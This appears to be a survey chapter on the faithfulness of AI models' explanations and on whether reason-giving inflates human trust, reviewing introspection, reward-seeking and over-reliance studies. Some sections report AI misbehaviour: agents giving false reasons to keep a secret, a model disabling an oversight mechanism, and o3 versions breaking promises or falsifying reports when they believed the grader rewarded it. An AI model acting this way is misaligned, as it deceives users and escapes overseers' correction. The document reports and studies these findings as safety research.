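Hint tests may stop working as models improve, because a model that ignores every hint gives the tester nothing to look for. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask instead whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what it will do in a similar case. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would say about another patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once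 with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.1 / 0.3, or a third.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped predict its answers, with gains between 11% and 37%. They helped more than explanations by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is among the best evidence that language models' explanations contain information about how they decide.

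The researchers think models have some privileged access to their own workings, but a model could also explain itself well without observing them. For example, training that makes a model weigh age heavily when diagnosing patients might also make it write a lot about age when explaining its diagnoses. An overseer who only wants to predict the model may not care which is true. However, the predictors in the study were also language models, and people may find the same explanations less useful. In the tank game described earlier, some people predicted worse after seeing explanations.

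Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

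The stated principle clearly can't fully explain this case, which may reflect a hidden preference about gender. But in most cases, the features most closely linked to misleading explanations were not protected characteristics such as sex or race. In predictions of people's income, for example, misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in sex, race or age, but were more common when they differed in education or occupation, which are more relevant to the task. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to put complicated judgements into words. Explanations improved with model size among small models, but there was no clear trend among the leading commercial ones.

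### Can a model observe its own states?

A model could give good explanations by guessing well. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a model's report about its internal state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different internal state would have led to a different report. The state's influence on the report must be internal, which rules out a model that learns about its state by reading what it has already written. The model must also register the state in some way before putting it into words.

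A language model's report about itself can be accurate without depending on what it describes. For example, a model can correctly say that it is a transformer, the standard design for language models, just because its developers trained it to say so. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about reports of internal states.

Lindsey tested whether a model's reports about its internal state depend on that state by changing the state. He recorded the model's internal activity as it read text in capital letters, subtracted its activity for a comparison text, and added the difference to its activity in an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In a successful trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before the injected pattern had affected any text it could have inferred this from. The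 best models succeeded about 20% of the time, and only when Lindsey injected the pattern at a suitable strength and in a suitable part of the network. He could not check some details in their reports, such as how intense the thought felt.

In another experiment, closer to asking for reasons, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model called it an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The model seems to have checked its earlier internal state, which is some evidence that its later account of a reply can draw on more than the transcript. The experiment also shows that this check can go wrong, since the model had not chosen the word in either case.

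Later work in 2026 has identified part of the mechanism and found clear limits. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports that someone has altered its state, and which position in the text it names. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state into a model. It changed the model's behaviour, and other tools could detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. The researchers could train the model to name the state without error, but without that training, the model reported it no more often than in matched control tests, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

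A state can therefore influence what a model does, and be present when it answers a question about itself, without appearing in the answer. Explaining a hotel booking would be even harder, because the model would need to identify which of several states had determined the choice. An experiment in which it detects a single injected concept doesn't test that.

### Agents with something to hide

A model may also give a false reason when the true one is available to it. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) built a simulated company in which AI agents divide up work on behalf of four employees. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, have told colleagues in private messages that they refuse to work with Bob because he has harassed them, but one of them has to work with him. Their agents can read these messages but have instructions not to reveal or hint at anything private. Another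 agent keeps asking anyone who declines a task for "the actual obstacle".

Among agents running on open-weight models, 135 out of 140 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of these, 107 gave the others a false reason or presented a true but secondary reason as the real one. For example, Alice's agent might claim that she was especially well suited to the other task, even though Alice had told a colleague she was unprepared for it. Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged evidence against such a claim but still concluded that it wasn't false.

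The researchers designed the situation so that no agent could be honest, keep the secret and get its employee the right task all at once, so the figures don't show how often agents mislead people in ordinary work. Agents could still decline to give a reason, and some did. What they disclosed also depended heavily on their instructions. With no mention of confidentiality, 71% revealed the wish to avoid Bob, compared with 29% under the standard instruction and 1% under a stronger one. A hotel agent told to keep its website's commissions confidential would be in a similar position if a customer asked why it had chosen a particular room, and better introspection wouldn't make its answer more honest.

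### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists found similar failures in people long before language models existed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when giving their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behavior by applying common theories about why anyone would act that way, rather than by observing what happened in their minds. Claude seems to do much the same when it says it added two numbers by carrying the 1.

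In experiments on choice blindness, people defend choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they usually explained the choice without hesitation, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. The model that accepted "bread" as its own word made a comparable mistake for a different reason. Lindsey had tampered with its internal record, not just with the result.

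These experiments show that people can give a reason fluently and confidently without knowing what made the difference. They don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. The stockings were identical, so shoppers who assumed they had a good reason for their choice were bound to be wrong. Someone who takes an umbrella because it looks like rain is probably right about why.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that many demands for transparency hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A customer who asks a human travel agent about the more expensive room accepts "you said the dates were provisional" without asking what happened in the agent's brain. On this view, explanations of a machine's decisions should likewise give the kind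 of reasons people give one another, and demanding its inner workings as well would be a double standard.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that some situations, such as automated driving, justify a double standard that demands more transparency from algorithms than from people. The failures of robots and coding agents in earlier sections may show why. When a component had broken or a tool was missing, the agent's reasons didn't help the person who had to fix the problem.

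Peters (2022) makes a different objection in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons*. People often try to live up to the reasons they give. A travel agent who claims to put flexibility first whenever dates are provisional has a motive to do so next time, because customers may hold them to it. Even a reason that was inaccurate when given can therefore become a good guide to later behaviour. Peters argues that AI explanation systems don't regulate themselves in this way, so people who expect them to will be misled.

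GPT-5.2's behaviour in the swerving dilemma fits this argument well, since it stopped following its stated principle when the pedestrians' sex changed. But the rest of Mayne and colleagues' results are partly evidence against the argument. The models answered each case separately, with no earlier explanation to stay consistent with, yet their explanations still helped predict what they would do. An agent that keeps a record of its past explanations might also act more consistently with them, as a person would, but this would need testing.

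Another practical argument for asking more of machines than of people is that machines are easier to check. A developer can change one word of a customer's request and run a software agent on the new version a hundred times, while nobody can put a human travel agent back in the same situation to try a different wording. If a false explanation could do serious harm, it seems reasonable to expect that kind of check, whether or not anyone could demand it of a person.

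### Do models have goals to report?

The tests described so far are based on the assumption that a model has reasons, which it may or may not report. Some researchers doubt that it is appropriate to describe language models in terms of beliefs and goals at all. The earlier finding that people readily use such words for machines doesn't show whether the words are appropriate.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want an AI system to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or signed separately for the water and the bird. Researchers relied on such anecdotes until Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. He found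 that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues think some AI researchers are repeating the mistake when they write that models "understand that they are scheming". In one experiment, researchers gave a model a goal and told it that nothing else mattered, and it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. It is unclear how much this shows about the model's goals without such a prompt. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to actors, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone offstage. They don't deny that scheming is possible, but they call for control conditions, clearer theories and less mentalistic language where the results don't support it.

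Some safety researchers accept most of these criticisms but reject the one about language. They argue that if a model consistently plays a helpful assistant, users have to deal with the assistant's beliefs and desires, and describing these is the clearest way to say what the model will do. Deception is also hard to define without mentioning what one party believes and wants another to believe.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend a modest version of this position. They think people can reasonably ascribe beliefs and desires to language models by default, but should withdraw the ascription if evidence counts against it. Consciousness requires more caution because it is more demanding to ascribe. A common objection is that models fail at tasks that anyone with the relevant ability would find easy, such as counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski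 and colleagues reply that a model receives the word in chunks rather than letters, so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also have predictable blind spots. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know the Ark was Noah's.

The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Summerfield and colleagues object to goal language that the evidence doesn't support, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that evidence can overturn such language. Both sides would benefit from experiments that could show a claim about a goal to be false.

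### Testing a claim about a goal

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind at Apollo Research and OpenAI. A language model trained by reinforcement learning often gets its rewards from an automatic grader that scores its outputs. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Asking the model which it learned may not help, because it can act on beliefs about the grader without mentioning them, or recognise the question as a test and give the answer it expects to score well.

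The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs and watched what it did. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, in which the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI system had responded, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. The measure is the gap between the two copies:

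gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and leadership opposes it − rate when their preferences are swapped

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader. The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that the others shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's preference might have been trying to please its users.

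Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of an open model to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, then measured whose side each took on coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think this version had learned its aim less thoroughly, and the original model already favoured the grader.

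They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its coding assignment only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
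| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise almost every time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who saw only that condition might have said that the model valued honesty, but its behavior in the other condition makes that explanation very hard to defend. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern. The grader's influence on coding style also grew during training, while the model's behavior in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less. This makes it less likely that the later versions had just become more responsive to the documents in general.

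The experiment has much of what Summerfield and colleagues ask for, including a comparison condition, a measurement and a prediction that could have failed. But the increase comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. Training a model on new documents might also change more than the intended belief. The researchers define reward-seeking by how a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, so the test can't show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

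A developer could adapt the test to find out whether the hotel agent chooses rooms to suit its users or to earn the website more commission. One copy of the agent would learn that refundable rooms earn the website more and that travellers dislike paying for flexibility. The other would learn the opposite on both points. If the agent booked refundable rooms mainly when they earned more, "I wanted you to be able to cancel" would look doubtful, even if the agent gave that reason every time. But even a large difference between the copies would only show a tendency over hundreds of bookings. The agent might still have chosen the 170-euro room in this particular case because it was at the top of the page.

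## Do reason-giving explanations inflate trust?

Trust is inflated when it rises without a matching rise in reliability. A user who asks the hotel agent why it spent more may be reassured by a reason that is false, or true but incomplete. They may then let the agent book the next trip unsupervised, or raise its spending limit, although it is no more reliable than before.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat trust as an attitude and over-reliance as a behaviour, such as accepting a wrong answer. Someone short of time may follow a system they hardly trust, so a questionnaire about trust can't replace a count of what people accept. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, say designers should aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance.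 An explanation serves that aim if it helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

### Why a study needs wrong answers

Suppose two similar groups of people judge the same 100 answers from an AI system, half of which are wrong. Only one group sees explanations with the answers.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted, out of 50 | 30 | 40 |
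| Wrong answers accepted, out of 50 | 25 | 35 |
| Correct judgements, out of 100 | 55 | 55 |

Explanations raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 80%, but people also accepted ten more wrong answers, so they made no more correct judgements than before. A researcher who tested only right answers would miss the increase in wrong answers accepted.

The effect of explanations also depends on how many of the answers are right. If 90 of the 100 answers were right and people accepted the same percentages of right and wrong ones, explanations would raise the number of correct judgements from 59 to 75. They would do so only by making people accept more answers, which helps when the system is nearly always right.

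Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this weakness in earlier studies that had concluded that explanations improved decisions. In those studies, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, and they would have done even better by accepting all its recommendations. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The explanations highlighted influential words or phrases in the reviews and gave short written arguments for the logic questions.

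People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not help significantly when people could already see the AI's confidence. On the beer reviews, people labelled 89% correctly with the confidence score and 88% when they also saw highlights explaining the AI's answer. Explaining that answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, it made them less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions, but about 5% more accurate on the book reviews. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books without help, which may have taught them to ignore the AI's advice.

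Highlighted words are a feature-based explanation, so over-reliance isn't limited to reasons. Reasons might still increase trust in ways other explanations don't. They may satisfy people just by having the form of a reason, give people a story coherent enough to seem true, or make a machine look like a competent agent.

### Reasons with nothing in them

In one experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues approached 120 people at a library photocopier and asked to go first. When the request was for only five pages, 60% agreed when given no reason, and 94% agreed when the experimenter said they were in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the experimenter said "because I have to make copies", even though this added no information to the request.

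Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with a diet app. Thirty people with IT backgrounds planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group read real explanations, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and the system's certainty. Another read placebo explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The table shows how many people out of ten gave each response.

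| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |

With groups of ten, these numbers are only suggestive. The placebo also made a substantive claim, that people would get the best result by following the recommendation. The reason it gave was circular (the algorithm had calculated the recommendation), but the group without explanations never read the claim. All four people who chose the salad after reading the placebo said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have believed the claim and ignored the word "since".

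Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one study in which placebo explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, and another in which they increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to rely on their own intuition. People who have their own opinion can probably dismiss an empty reason more easily than people who have no other basis for judging.

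Placebo explanations also seem to teach people less. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes work on chess puzzles in which people did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebos.

### A good case for a wrong answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) based their experiment on a language model's ability to write a fluent case for either side of many questions. They picked 12 factual questions with two possible answers, each of which more than half of the people in a pilot had answered incorrectly. They asked ChatGPT why the correct answer was correct, and then why the incorrect answer was correct. Each of the 308 participants answered eight of the questions with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources,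 both or neither.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates science and maths problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. The participants couldn't easily check these answers. Each participant judged four right answers and four wrong ones. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either the reasoning the model had written before answering, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

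| Task | What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions | Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Factual questions | Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Factual questions | Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Factual questions | Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |
| Exam problems | Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Exam problems | Model's reasoning | 75% | 54% |
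| Exam problems | Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Exam problems | Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Exam problems | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

On the factual questions, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, perhaps because people already accepted most of the wrong ones. Readers rated Theta's justifications equally good whether the answer was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51). Explanations also made people less curious. When the answer was wrong, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question after seeing only the answer, compared with 28% after also reading an explanation.

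The exam results are less clear than the paper's summary of them. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. In their own figures, however, the reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones where it was. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

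false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

This rate was highest, at 47%, for people who saw no explanation. It was 44% with a one-sided argument and 41% with arguments for and against, so by this measure every kind of explanation helped a little. Each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

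The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. When Palod and colleagues asked whether each explanation had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer, people said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 57% of the reasoning traces. A different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they contained no record of how the first model reached its answers. People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the reasoning helpful and 36% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%).

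People seem to be less persuaded by explanations that contradict themselves, as we would expect if coherence is what persuades them. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues didn't plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed in other ways.

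### What readers miss in flawed reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors deliberately. Each of their 800 participants read one moral case, consisting of a picture, a short description, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The reasoning was either clean or contained one error:

- an omission, which removed a step that the verdict depended on
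- a contradiction between one step and another
- a fabrication, which added a detail found in neither the picture nor the description

Half of the verdicts matched the case's label in its source collection, and half contradicted it. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

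| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust in the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Fabrication | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Flawed reasoning lowered trust, so the mere presence of an argument was not enough to reassure readers. They caught about two thirds of the contradictions and fabrications. Omissions were much harder to catch, and the 39% overstates how many readers found them, since 15.5% reported an error even when there was none. To notice an omission, a reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. Some readers may also have considered the missing step too obvious to need stating.

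Omissions were the most common error in the reasoning that six AI models produced without any tampering. The hotel agent could easily make this error by mentioning free cancellation and leaving out the website's commission. Its explanation would then contain nothing false for the user to catch.

Readers who missed an error in the system's reasoning gave it an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for reasoning without errors, while readers who reported an error gave it 1.99. This comparison can't show that noticing the error caused the difference, because people who already distrusted the system may have looked harder for errors.

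Trust correlated with agreement (r = 0.82). Readers trusted the system more when it gave fabricated reasoning for the expected verdict (3.02) than when it gave clean reasoning for the opposite one (1.97). They also reported errors in 27% of the clean explanations for opposite verdicts, compared with 4% of those for expected verdicts. Park and colleagues see a risk that people don't examine reasoning when they like its conclusion. That may be so, but part of the correlation is reasonable, because someone who thinks a moral verdict is wrong has a reason not to want more verdicts from the same system, however tidy its argument.

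The researchers also varied the tone. When explanations used confident phrases such as "it is evident that", 40.5% of readers reported an error, compared with 47% for neutral wording and 50% for hedged wording. Trust barely changed. These averages seem to include explanations without errors, so a confident tone may have prevented some false alarms as well as hiding real errors. The drop in reported errors was largest for omissions, where readers had the least evidence to judge by.

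Because everyone in this experiment read some reasoning, it shows how flaws in reasoning affect trust, but not whether people trust a system more for giving reasons at all. Asking readers whether there was an error may also have made them more alert to errors than a customer reading a booking confirmation would be.

### Do reasons make a machine seem more capable?

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) summarises a theory that explanations build trust partly by helping people see an AI system as an intentional agent with beliefs and goals. If this is the main way explanations build trust, reasons should inflate trust more than numbers or diagrams do.

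*The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared reasons with mechanisms by showing people a video of three robots carrying food to stranded space explorers. Some viewers had a background in AI and others had none. The robots all made the same moves. One justified each move in ordinary language, another only stated what it was doing, and the third displayed the numbers behind its choice, which were its learned estimates of how good each available move was.

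Both groups trusted the numbers too much, and people with an AI background did so more. Viewers could see from the numbers which move scored highest but not why, so they couldn't tell a sound choice from a lucky one. Displays that look like mechanistic explanations can therefore inflate trust too, and the people most susceptible may include developers and auditors, whose job is to be sceptical. However, Ehsan and colleagues measured impressions, such as how intelligent each robot seemed. The robots also completed the task without failing, so viewers had no bad decision to accept or reject.

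Reasons had no special effect on trust in other work either. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that rules, pictures and written explanations of an optimisation program all raised people's overall trust scores. Rules significantly increased scores on five of the six parts of the questionnaire, while written explanations did so on only one.

Most of the written explanations in these experiments also weren't strictly reason explanations. As Kim and colleagues point out, theirs were arguments that an answer was correct, not claims about why the model gave it. For example, "Refundable rooms are sensible when dates may change" is an argument for a booking, whereas "I wanted you to be able to cancel" is a claim about why the agent made it. People may find both persuasive, but findings about such arguments don't necessarily apply to claims about the agent's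 reasons. Researchers could test the effect of reasons directly by showing people the same good and bad bookings, explained by either a reason or a mechanism in equally confident wording, and counting how many good and bad bookings they accepted.

### When explanations lower trust

Explanations don't always increase trust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classification experiment in which people significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that explanations never raised people's self-reported trust in a text classifier, and lowered it for the most accurate version. People distrusted a very poor version regardless of its explanation. Winikoff also concludes that full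 explanations of what the pancake robot and the drone had done reduced trust compared with no explanation.

These results count against the idea that any explanation will inflate trust. But people who distrust an accurate system because it explains itself badly are also misjudging its reliability. A customer could stop using the hotel agent because it explained a sensible booking clumsily, or keep using it after a bad booking because the explanation was good.

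Real conversations suggest that people do challenge chatbots' answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. When a chatbot made a claim or recommendation that the user could check, the user's next message questioned or disputed it 29% of the time. Among people looking for information, a visible reasoning trace was more strongly associated with disputing the answer than with asking for evidence. The transcripts don't show which answers were wrong, so we can't tell from them whether people challenged the right ones.

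### What reduces over-reliance

The most direct remedy is to make checking easy. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system against the benefit of catching a mistake. Reading an explanation is often as much work as doing the task, so people skip it and accept the answer. They tested this argument in five studies with 731 people, who tried to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help.

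In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. In harder ones, where solving the maze alone took much more effort than checking the explanation, explanations reduced over-reliance. Simpler explanations and a larger payment for a correct answer each reduced it further. But a person can check a claimed route against the maze, while the hotel user has nothing on the screen to check "I wanted you to be able to cancel" against.

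Links to sources gave Theta's users something to check. Without an explanation, sources raised acceptance of right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78% to 68%. When an explanation accompanied the sources, acceptance of wrong answers rose back to 77%. Sources also help only people who use them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Outside the laboratory, users may have few links to open. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 32% of the chatbots' checkable answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The exported records may have lost some links.

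Presenting both sides of the case is promising but unproven. In the exam experiment, people shown both sides accepted wrong answers least often, at 47%, but that group had only 25 people. Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar by explaining the AI's second choice as well as its first whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate.

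Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures led people to accept fewer wrong recommendations, but also fewer right ones. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A travel website that chose its agent's explanations by customer ratings would probably have dropped those versions.

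## How can reasons be tied to evidence about what the agent did?

A language model's account of its own reasons can be false, and an agent built on one has no goal-plan tree that shows the true ones. An overseer who wants to explain the agent by its goals can instead use records of its behaviour as evidence for or against a proposed goal or belief. An outsider can check such an explanation, but only against what the records contain.

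### Counting what an agent does

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, describe a method for agents whose inner workings nobody can inspect. They observe the agent many times and build a policy graph of its behaviour. Each node is a state, a simplified description of a situation such as "holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup". Each edge is an arrow from one state to another, labelled with the fraction of times the agent, when in the first state, took a certain action and ended up in the second.

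The graph becomes intention-aware when a person adds a desire, defined as a particular action in a particular kind of state. The desire is the observer's hypothesis, and the agent may contain nothing resembling it. The agent's intention towards the desire is the probability that it will go on to fulfil it from its current state *s*:

*I*(*s*) = the sum of the probabilities of all paths from *s* that fulfil the desire

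The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, including the desired action at the end.

Suppose a developer has recorded several hundred bookings by the hotel agent and sorted the situations it faced into four states. The proposed desire is to pay when a refundable room is in the basket.

| State | What the agent does next, and how often | Intention |
| --- | --- | --- |
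| Results: a list of rooms is on the screen | Opens a room's cancellation terms (50%), puts a refundable room in the basket (20%) or puts a non-refundable room in the basket (30%) | 0.54 |
| Terms: the cancellation terms are open | Puts a refundable room in the basket (80%) or a non-refundable one (20%) | 0.72 |
| Refundable basket | Pays (90%) or gives up (10%) | 0.90 |
| Non-refundable basket | Pays or gives up | 0 |

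Two paths lead from the list of results to the desired payment:

- by way of the terms: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36
- straight to the basket: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

Together they give 0.54. A real agent can also go back and forth between pages, which creates infinitely many paths. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the desired action and stops following a path once its contribution becomes negligible.

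The software uses these numbers to answer three questions. If the user asks what the agent intends, it lists every desire whose intention reaches a threshold that the user sets. The hotel agent already intends to book a refundable room when it sees the results if the threshold is 0.5, but only when the terms are open or a refundable room is in the basket if the threshold is 0.6. If the user asks why the agent opened the terms, the software replies that this raised the intention from 0.54 to 0.72. If the user asks how the agent will fulfil the desire, it lists the most promising steps. If the agent puts a non-refundable room in the basket, the intention drops to zero and the software can't explain the action by this desire. The developer would have to propose another, such as saving money.

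A low threshold lets the user explain more of the agent's behaviour, but the agent will more often fail to do what the explanation leads the user to expect.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried the method on a video game in which two agents cook and serve onion soup, building each graph from 1,500 games. At one point, an agent stood at a pot of finished soup with a dish in its hands, yet its intention to serve was only 0.505. Scooping up the soup raised this by 0.08 on average. The graph also helped the researchers find out why the figure was so low, which the statement that the agent wanted to serve soup would not have explained. The other agent was near the dishes and might have been fetching one too. When it got stuck holding a dish it couldn't fill, it stopped cooking, so the first agent often left the soup for its partner to serve.

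The method works less well for the behaviour that users most want explained. It offers no way to reason about a course of action that the agent never took while under observation. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024), a longer account of the method, adds that the critical states that need explaining are often less frequent, so the estimates for them rest on little data. The hotel agent's customers word every request differently, so its developer would have to reduce the requests to a few facts to see any state often enough. Any fact left out of the states couldn't appear in an explanation. The researchers did not test whether people understand or benefit from the explanations.

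### An easy goal or a wanted one?

An agent may be likely to reach a goal because it is trying to, or because the goal is hard to avoid. Montese (2026) points out in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that the intention value mixes the two, since each edge combines the agent's choice of action with the way the world responds. The value can also be low for an agent that is doing its best. In one layout of the cooking game, an agent spent 80% of its time waiting for its partner to pass it onions, and the method attributed no intention to it while it waited.

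Montese's remedy, still in development, is to also calculate a "potential intention", the highest intention value the agent could reach if it chose every action with the desire in mind. In the four-state example, all the percentages reflect the agent's own choices, so an agent that always picked a refundable room and always paid would score 1. The actual agent's 0.54 is well below that, which suggests it often has other priorities. For the cook without onions, the potential would be low too, so its low intention would be weak evidence of what it wanted.

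A maximum alone doesn't fully solve the problem, because a goal that is easy enough will be reached by agents that don't care about it. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, also calculate the lowest chance that any reasonable way of acting would give. They use it in two measures:

intention quotient = (agent's chance − lowest chance) / (highest chance − lowest chance)

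scope of agency = highest chance − lowest chance

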